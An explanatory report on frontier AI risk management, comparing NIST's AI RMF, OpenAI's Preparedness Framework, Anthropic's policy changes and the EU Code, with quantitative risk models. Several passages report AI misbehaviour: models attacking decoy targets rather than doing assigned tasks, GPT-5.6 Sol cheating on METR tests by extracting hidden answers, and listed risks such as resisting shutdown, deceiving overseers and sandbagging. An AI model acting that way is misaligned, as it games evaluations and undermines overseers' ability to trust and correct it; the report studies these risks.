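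The Fukushima Daiichi plant had external power lines, emergency generators and backup batteries, so a list of its safeguards would have included several sources of power. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the external lines, and the tsunami that followed disabled emergency generators and several of the batteries at once. Ee and colleagues cite the view that the owner should have waterproofed some of this equipment or moved it to higher ground. Either change would have made the plant safer without adding anything to the list.

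A frontier developer can make a similar mistake. It might train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add a filter that checks the model's answers. If each safeguard misses one dangerous request in 20, and the misses are independent, one in 400 gets past both. But if the developer built the filter from the same model, a disguised request that gets past one may also get past the other, and as many as one in 20 could get through. A gap analysis would list two safeguards in either case.

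Ee and colleagues recommend that developers use the AI RMF for breadth, choose the subcategories that matter most, and apply several independent measures to each. For Map 1.1, a developer could have separate teams list possible misuses by different methods, then ask another group to challenge their conclusions. One team might work through imagined scenarios while another starts from a list of known risks. If the available measures are inadequate for the level of risk, the developer may need to invent better ones and delay deployment until it has them.

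They did not hold the 2023 commitments to this standard, because the commitments were too brief and the field was too young. They instead checked for at least one promise per outcome, so a subcategory that passes may still depend on a single weak safeguard.

Ee and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with nuclear power has limits. Reactors come in a small number of well-understood designs, engineers can estimate how often their hardware fails, and operators can return a plant to a safe state by shutting it down. AI systems can fail in far more varied ways, and the failure rate of their safeguards is harder to estimate. Ee and colleagues therefore borrow mostly from cybersecurity, where systems change quickly and attackers look for weak points.

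### Mapping by stage of development

The AI RMF's subcategories mostly do not specify when an organisation should do the work. Ee and colleagues' lifecycle approach makes timing visible by assigning activities to six phases of a model's life. They adapted the phases from a model by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and added details from developers such as OpenAI. Sorting the 2023 commitments by phase reveals a gap that the first mapping missed:

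| Phase | Commitments |
| --- | --- |
| Plan scope and design architecture | Research on societal risks |
| Collect and process data | None |
| Train and align model | None |
| Evaluate, iterate and mitigate | Security testing; ways to identify AI-generated content |
| Staged deployment | Public reporting |
| Operate and monitor | Reporting of vulnerabilities by outsiders |
| Several phases | Information sharing; protection of model weights |

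No commitment applies specifically to data collection or training, when a developer shapes what the model will be able to do. During data collection, for instance, a developer could remove research on how to make pathogens more dangerous. Ee and colleagues favour such early measures because developers find it hard to make a model forget what it has learned. Even without that research, a model may work out dangerous answers from other material.

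The accord partly fills the gap. Its controls apply during training as well as deployment, so a company that follows it should notice some dangers before a model is finished. It does not mention the choice of training data.

The lifecycle approach has the opposite weakness to the AI RMF. Two of the seven commitments don't fit any single phase, and governance doesn't fit one well either, so an organisation that used only this approach could overlook them. In 2023 there was also no agreed list of activities for each phase, so companies had to write their own.

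### Mapping by attack

Both of these approaches start from what the developer does. In the threat-based approach, the analyst instead lists the steps an attacker would take and asks what would stop each one. For example, somebody who wants a model's help with a pathogen might open an account under a false name, disguise the request as schoolwork, split it into harmless-looking parts and then combine the answers. A developer that traces these steps may discover that its filter checks each answer separately but not the combination. Neither of the other mappings would reveal this problem, because both would record only that the developer has a filter.

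Cybersecurity teams already work this way with ATT&CK, a database of attackers' methods maintained by the research organisation MITRE. In 2023 it described more than 300 techniques, grouped under 14 aims such as avoiding detection. Ee and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of security professionals from 325 medium-sized and large companies. 81% of the companies used ATT&CK, but only 57% of respondents said it helped them find gaps in their security tools. Other answers suggest that many companies had trouble connecting the techniques to the products they used and the events they observed.

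MITRE also has a database for AI, called ATLAS, but in 2023 it mainly covered attacks on AI systems. Ee and colleagues proposed expanding it to include attacks carried out with AI, such as using a model to develop a bioweapon. They had too little material to apply the threat-based approach to the 2023 commitments. They also warned that a detailed public list of such attacks could serve as a manual for attackers, and suggested sharing it only with those who need it for defence.

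A threat-based analysis covers misuse best. It could also help with loss of control, because Ee and colleagues count AI systems that pursue their own goals as possible attackers. It is much weaker on correlated failure, which needs no attacker. For correlated failure, Ee and colleagues recommended that CISA examine up to ten of the country's most vulnerable "national critical functions", such as supplying water or distributing electricity, and review the results every year or two. CISA would assess both attacks that use AI and failures of the AI each function depends on. An agency that looked at the whole electricity supply could notice that many operators rely on the same model.

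## Deciding how much risk is unacceptable

Companies can test a model thoroughly without deciding which results would make them stop. The 2023 commitments and the 2026 accord set no limit on risk, and the AI RMF leaves the limit to each organisation. Developers' own safety policies and a European code of practice go further.

### Why NIST prescribes no limit

In *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not specify how much risk is tolerable, because that depends on context and organisations have different priorities and resources. It expects tolerances to change as AI systems and social norms change. It also warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt uses up resources needed to address more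 serious risks.

These reasons suit a hospital's scheduling software, because the hospital has to deal with the complaints if it tolerates too much risk. A frontier developer would bear little of the loss from a catastrophe, so it could set its limit far too high.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects to earn $2 billion by releasing a model that might cause a $1 trillion disaster. The company can lose at most $100 billion. If it considers only its own money, releasing the model is profitable on average as long as the chance of disaster is below 2%, because 2% of $100 billion is $2 billion. If it had to pay for all the damage, the chance would have to be below 0.2%. The company's limit is ten times too high because the damage is ten times what the company can lose.

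The example leaves out the model's benefits to users, which might justify accepting more than 0.2%. It also leaves out executives' consciences and their fear of prosecution, which might lead them to accept less than 2%. But there is no reason to expect that including these factors would make the two limits equal.

Measuring "risk bearing capacity", a standard technique described by Ziosi and colleagues, would not close the gap either. This capacity is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals, so it limits the danger to the company but not to outsiders.

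In its 2022 comments on the second draft of the AI RMF, the civil-liberties group ACLU asked NIST to address organisations' desire for profit and how risk tolerance differs across society. It also asked for more guidance on whether to build a system at all. California has since alleged in court that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

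NIST tells organisations to follow existing rules on risk where there are any, and it lists policymakers among those who may influence risk tolerances. A legislature could therefore limit the risk that companies may accept from frontier models without contradicting the framework.

Regulators already do this for other dangerous technologies. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples:

- In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet flying 50 million hours a year would have one such failure every 20 years on average.
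- In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

Safety engineers often require organisations to reduce risks that fall between two such limits to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The executives in the earlier example tolerated a 1% chance that their model would enable a mass-casualty attack, which would be well above the nuclear limit. Even spread over ten years of use, that is about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the level at which a British regulator finds a risk of death unacceptable. The attack would also cause many deaths.

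However, a numerical limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. This is harder for frontier models, which lack the long operating records of aircraft and reactors.

### Two kinds of threshold

A risk threshold is a limit stated as a probability and severity of harm, such as at most a one in 1,000 chance per year that a model enables an attack killing 1,000 people. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stated safeguards become necessary. For instance, a developer might decide that any model able to guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen can be released only with filters that block such help.

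In its first draft of AI 800-1, guidance on the misuse of powerful models, NIST recommended comparing risk estimates with a risk threshold to decide whether to deploy. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, researchers at the non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) writing in their own names, disagreed in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, arguing that risk estimates were still too unreliable to settle such decisions. If the threshold is one in 1,000, and one competent analyst estimates the risk at one in 100,000 while another estimates it at one in 50, the decision depends on which analyst the company believes, and a company that wants to release its model has a reason to believe the lower estimate.

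Schuett and colleagues wanted developers to set capability thresholds in advance and test models against them. A developer would deploy a model only if it lacked the dangerous capabilities or had adequate safeguards. Risk estimates could inform the decision but would not determine it.

Testers can measure capabilities more reliably than risks, though not perfectly. A test can overstate the danger if the model has memorised the answers to questions about weapons, or if it has a dangerous ability that real users fail to draw out or benefit from. A test that fails to draw out an ability understates the danger, which is a worse error.

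Schuett and colleagues wanted to keep risk thresholds, which they considered more principled than capability thresholds. A capability threshold on its own gives no reason for where it is set, such as why a developer should add safeguards when a model can help novices and not earlier. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability thresholds often leave out outside factors, such as how many people want to carry out an attack. This makes it harder for developers to justify their safeguards or decide how strong those safeguards must be.

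The GovAI researchers' solution was to use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. Here is how that could work, with invented numbers. Suppose the limit is a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack per year, and 100 people a year try to use the model for one. Multiplying the number of attempts by each attempt's chance of success gives the approximate yearly risk:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help | Yearly chance of an attack | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
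| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 | 99% |

The capability threshold is the level at which an attempt has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, because above that level the developer needs safeguards to stay within the limit. The developer can use the same calculation to work out how strong those safeguards must be. If 1,000 people a year tried instead of 100, the threshold would fall to a one-in-a-million chance, even for the same model.

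This method still depends on uncertain estimates, but the developer makes them before it has a finished model or a launch date to protect, and can publish them for others to criticise. A specific number is easier to argue about than whether safeguards are "adequate". For example, a biosecurity expert could object that 100 attempts is far too low.

Someone still has to choose the one-in-1,000 limit. Schuett and colleagues mention several methods: borrowing limits from other industries, weighing harms against benefits, surveying the public, and examining the risks that people already accept or live with. There was no agreed best practice for choosing among them. The Berkeley profile's guidance on Map 1.5 also does not specify the figure.

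### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

Developers set most of today's capability thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, which are their own policies for severe risks from their most capable models. When the GovAI researchers wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published such frameworks, and another 13 companies had signalled that they would publish theirs by February 2025.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability and sets two levels in each:

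| Area | High | Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
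| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, which may show in a sustained fivefold speed-up of progress |

When a model reaches High in any area, OpenAI requires stronger security controls. For biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, it also requires safeguards against misuse before release. A model with High cyber capability needs further safeguards before large-scale use inside OpenAI, in case the model itself acts against the company's intentions.

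At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Its rule for all three areas is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI names the dangers, describes capability levels in advance and attaches an action to each level. A developer that followed only the AI RMF could do none of this. OpenAI also specifies how severe a harm it wants to prevent, but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. It will deploy a model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One executive might take that to mean a 1 in 100 chance, and another a 1 in a million chance. Without a stated probability, outsiders can check whether a model has reached the High capability level but not whether its safeguards are good enough.

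OpenAI tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The requirement that a risk be measurable keeps the list practical, but it leaves out some dangers that may be just as serious. OpenAI puts these in "Research Categories", which include:

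- resisting shutdown and replicating without human help;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers;
- sandbagging in safety tests;
- assisting with nuclear or radiological weapons.

Much of what could lead to loss of control is therefore on the research list, which has no High or Critical levels. OpenAI still attaches responses to the items on that list. For instance, if a model with High capability in a tracked area shows a tendency to undermine safeguards, OpenAI's case for those safeguards must hold despite that tendency. Correlated failure is on neither the tracked list nor the research list.

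An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

### GPT-6 Astra and the rule to halt

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rule in August 2026. On 7 August it determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capability. On 18 August it announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks) on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many other tasks involving Astra were to stay paused until they met new security requirements, while some that already met them continued.

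On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The evidence included a test in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected web browser and combined them to run commands on the underlying computer. In the same post, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026).

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how strictly one reads it. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all development until it had a written Critical standard. Instead, it stopped some work and continued the rest under controls it was still extending. In its defence, the rating was only preliminary until September, and by then OpenAI had described safeguards against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. It had also made a considerable sacrifice by delaying its own research.

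The rule would have a weakness even if OpenAI followed it perfectly. OpenAI must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it writes the specification itself, so the halt lasts only as long as OpenAI needs to write a standard and decide that it is good enough. If OpenAI had written the Critical standard in 2025, before it had a product to release, outsiders could have compared Astra with that standard.

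OpenAI published some evidence about the safeguards. In tests where people or programs tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, so about one in 12 got past the model's own refusals. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI has further layers of protection, including separate programs that detect abuse, but its post gives no figure for all the layers together.

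OpenAI also tested whether models would attack decoy targets instead of doing a difficult assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. These results are good evidence that Astra behaves better in such tests, but they don't show that the risk of severe harm is low enough, because a more capable model can do more damage when its safeguards fail.

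OpenAI has since moved more of its checks to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI wants this documentation to develop into safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. By November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

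The review before internal use fills a gap that Ziosi and colleagues had noted. Developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they make that decision.

Safety cases may also give false confidence. Ziosi and colleagues point out that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and are less useful when hazards are numerous or hard to model. OpenAI calls them an aspiration and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

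On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can therefore publish criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders still decide whether the risk is acceptable.

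### Limits under competition

A company may also abandon a limit if its competitors don't have one. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

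A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may soon have the most capable model in the world, and total risk may rise. But the condition also removes the obligation to pause in a close race, when developers are under the most pressure to take risks. If the three leading developers were close together and all adopted Anthropic's condition, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, even if all three believed their safeguards were inadequate.

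Anthropic still has capability thresholds, including CB-2, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore add substantially to risk while remaining below a particular threshold.

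Companies can also slow down without having promised to, but outsiders cannot rely on them to do so. Anthropic decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report.

OpenAI has proposed common limits to address this problem. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the industry to agree on a series of capability thresholds and require each developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing one. Common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve.

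OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity gives a single number, but it is only distantly related to harm and does not show whether a model can, for example, break into a power station. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which could correct some of these faults.

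The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Without enforcement, a common threshold would have the same problem as Anthropic's old pledge, because each company would keep to it only as long as it trusted the others to do the same.

### The European Code of Practice

The European Union has a body that enforces some of these duties. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

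Ziosi and colleagues describe much of the process. A developer models how each hazard could lead to harm and estimates the risk as a score, as a probability or in another suitable form. It compares the estimate with acceptance criteria, allowing a safety margin. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer adds safeguards and reassesses the risk, halts deployment, or withdraws a model already on the market. It must also explain in a report on the model why it decided to proceed.

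The safety margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that attackers get around the safeguards. In the invented example above, the developer needed safeguards once an attempt had a one-in-100,000 chance of success. If the developer thought better software tools might triple that chance after release, it should put them in place at about one in 300,000 instead.

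The Code leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer with a high tolerance can still write lenient criteria. But those criteria must cover named dangers, and the developer must justify them. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

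For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. That is far less than the damage from a catastrophe, but the company can be fined even if no catastrophe occurs. An executive who ignores a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster may take a likely fine more seriously.

| | AI RMF 1.0 | OpenAI's framework | EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazards named | No specific catastrophic hazards in the Core | Biological and chemical threats, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation |
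| Limit stated | None; the organisation sets its own tolerance | High and Critical capability levels, with no acceptable probability | None; the developer sets acceptance criteria and allows a safety margin |
| Consequence of crossing it | Development and deployment "should cease" until the organisation can manage the risk | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI specifies them | More safeguards and another assessment, a halt to deployment, or withdrawal |
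| Outside check | Optional, because independent internal experts are enough | Four assessors since November 2026, under separate agreements; OpenAI decides | Independent assessors under specified conditions; the Commission can enforce the AI Act |

OpenAI's framework is the most specific about capabilities, and the Code provides the strongest outside check. A developer that follows both is in a much better position than one that uses only the AI RMF, but it still decides for itself what probability of catastrophe is acceptable. None of the three documents lists correlated failure as a main hazard.

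### Where frontier developers depart from established practice

Some shortcomings in company frameworks come from ignoring methods that other industries have long used. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks often lack the safety margins that the Code requires. Developers also use capability thresholds differently. Some stop development or release when a model crosses a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. A regulator who reads that two models have crossed a biological threshold may therefore learn little about which is more dangerous. Aviation companies cannot differ in this way because the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

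Developers also tend to judge a new model by its "marginal risk", the risk it adds to a baseline. If a dangerous recipe is already in every library, a model that repeats it adds little risk. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can build up unnoticed if the baseline keeps moving. Suppose each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, and the developer approves each because the increase is small. After ten models, the risk is about 2.6 times the original level.

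OpenAI avoids part of this problem by measuring its High biological level against the tools available in 2021. A fixed date keeps each new model from becoming the baseline for the next. Other developers use different baselines, including human performance and competitors' models. A company that compares its models with competitors' can truthfully report that they add little risk, even as the total risk from the industry grows.

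Frontier developers also mostly decide on one hazard at a time, and their frameworks often don't explain how to judge the total risk. If a model has ten independent hazards, each just within a limit of one in 1,000 per year, the chance that at least one leads to disaster in a given year is about one in 100. Established methods can combine such figures, but Ziosi and colleagues doubt that these methods transfer easily to frontier AI, where the hazards may interact and range from pandemics to the erosion of trust.

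Some industries let an organisation accept a larger risk in one place if it reduces risk by at least as much elsewhere. This makes sense for two similar causes of aircraft accidents, but it makes much less sense to accept a higher risk of a pandemic because a model has become fairer or leaks less personal data. Ziosi and colleagues leave open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. An unacceptable catastrophic risk probably should, because no improvement in the model's other behaviour would undo the deaths.

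## Estimating rare and severe harm

A threshold is of little use if a developer cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. In the AI RMF, this assessment is part of the Measure function, which also includes gathering feedback on how well an organisation's measurements work (Measure 4).

Measuring harm and adjusting the system in response works well for harms that happen often. A bank that uses AI to screen loan applications can count wrongful refusals every month, change the software and see whether the count falls. If its metric misses some kind of error, customers will complain and the bank can correct the metric. A developer worried that its model could help someone cause a pandemic has no such counts or complaints to learn from.

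### Two invented risks

Many organisations rank risks with a five-by-five matrix. They score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for severity, then multiply the scores. Here is how that could work for two invented risks:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency | 20 incidents a year | 1-in-10,000 chance a year |
| Loss each time | $1 million | $1 trillion |
| Likelihood score | 5 | 1 |
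| Severity score | 2 | 5 |
| Matrix score | 10 | 5 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $100 million |

The matrix ranks A above B, although B's expected loss is five times as large. The scores understate large differences. One occurrence of B costs a million times as much as one of A, but B's severity score is only two and a half times as high. B would also still score 5 if its loss rose to $100 trillion, because 5 is the highest score.

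Wider bands help analysts compare rare, severe harms with frequent, smaller ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-level matrix by other researchers whose bands span orders of magnitude. With such a scale, an analyst can add the exponents for likelihood and severity instead of multiplying scores. Risk A happens roughly 10¹ times a year and costs 10⁶ dollars, so it scores 7. Risk B has a probability of 10⁻⁴ and costs 10¹² dollars, so it scores 8 and ranks above A.

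The AI RMF does not prescribe either kind of matrix. Measure 1.1 leaves the choice of approach to the organisation, and Ziosi and colleagues note that a separate standard, IEC 31010, gives guidance on choosing among techniques. A company could use the five-by-five matrix, start with Risk A because it has the higher score, and believe it had started with its most significant risk.

Multiplying the real figures avoids this mistake but requires a probability for B, which is a guess. If the guess could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, B's expected loss could be from $1 million to $10 billion a year. That range runs from much less than A's expected loss to 500 times as much.

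Using the middle estimate of a harm's probability can greatly understate the expected loss. Suppose a developer considers three probabilities of a $1 trillion loss equally plausible: one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100. The average expected loss is about $3.4 billion, 34 times the figure from the middle estimate, and 99% of it comes from the highest probability. Uncertainty about the probability of a severe harm is therefore itself a reason for concern.

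Waiting for more data helps with A but hardly helps with B. After five years, an organisation will have seen about 100 incidents of A and will know its rate to within about 20%. Thirty years without a disaster would be 74% likely even if B's true probability were one in 100 a year, and 99.7% likely if it were one in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability was no higher than one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a disaster. A record without disasters can still rule out the highest estimates. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on that risk, but that limit comes from a period when attackers had weaker models.

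### Capability tests as indirect evidence

Developers instead measure a model's performance in tests, which they can observe. A high score does not show that an attacker could do the practical work with the model's help.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the practical work directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing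 a virus.

Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

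Success was so rare that the trial was too small to detect a doubling of the odds reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find, but they had only eight weeks and one four-hour lesson in using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The models tested are now more than a year old. The Frontier Model Forum helped to fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

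The trial suggests that a developer that infers danger from written test scores alone may overestimate how much a model helps beginners. Leading models had outperformed experts on written questions about laboratory methods, yet both groups of novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts write most of these questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Relying on written scores could also lead a developer to underestimate how much a model helps trained biologists, whom the trial did not study.

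Tests of software skill resemble the real work more closely, but even there a scoring rule can decide the result. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with those attempts:

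| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same tests, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. There are good arguments for both extremes. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task. But finding and exploiting a bug is close to what a cyberattacker does, so counting it as failure could understate the danger.

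METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had shared. That judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on evidence from the model's developer. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

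METR found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. An improved score could therefore reflect either better behaviour or better concealment, and METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

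### Multiplying the steps

Barrett and colleagues advise developers to keep tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure. This keeps a risk like B on a developer's list but does not produce an estimate of it. Tracking is more useful if the developer also writes down what would change its assessment, such as a laboratory trial in which novices with AI succeed twice as often as those without.

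A scenario model does. The analyst picks one route to harm, divides it into steps and estimates each step separately. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, use this formula for attacks:

Yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their most detailed example is ransomware, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. The victims are small and medium-sized businesses. Without AI, the most likely chances of success at each step are:

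- getting into the network, 60%;
- running malicious code, 50%;
- gaining administrator rights, 70%;
- finding the valuable systems, 85%;
- spreading to them, 65%;
- collecting data, 90%;
- keeping in contact with the malicious software, 90%;
- copying the data out, 85%;
- encrypting the victim's files, 80%.

Each figure assumes that the attackers have completed the earlier steps, so the analyst can multiply all nine to get an overall chance of success of 6.4%. Ten criminal groups making 200 attempts each would succeed 128 times a year. At about $0.8 million per success, the yearly harm is $102 million.

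Dividing the estimate into steps makes it easier to see where AI could matter. If a model made the malicious code run every time, the overall chance of success would double, while making data collection certain would raise it by only a ninth. But errors also multiply, so if each of the nine chances is 10% too high, the result is about 2.4 times what it should be.

Some of the inputs are themselves chains of guesses. Murray and colleagues arrived at ten groups by starting with about 700 criminal affiliates. They assumed that 200 of these were groups with the right level of skill, that 80 of the 200 attacked businesses of this size, that 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and that ten of the 32 got in through software flaws. Other plausible fractions gave estimates from one group to 40.

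They then estimated how the inputs would change if the attackers had unrestricted access to the best AI available in late 2025. The table gives the most likely values, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets:

| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) |
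| Total harm per year | $102m, by simple multiplication | $103m ($8.8m to $1.75bn) |

The two totals are not comparable, even though they are almost equal. The first is the product of single values, while the second is the peak of a lopsided distribution from 100,000 simulated draws. The range is more informative, and its upper end is about 200 times its lower end.

The true uncertainty is probably even greater. The figures with AI come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Murray and colleagues prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than those of human experts. The human experts also expected AI to cause a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases over ten times the model's estimate.

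In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI would reduce the harm. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' claims that AI tools would slow attackers, and partly to ranges that were too narrow. Cutting off the high end of a lopsided range lowers its average, just as leaving out the one-in-100 estimate would make Risk B look far smaller.

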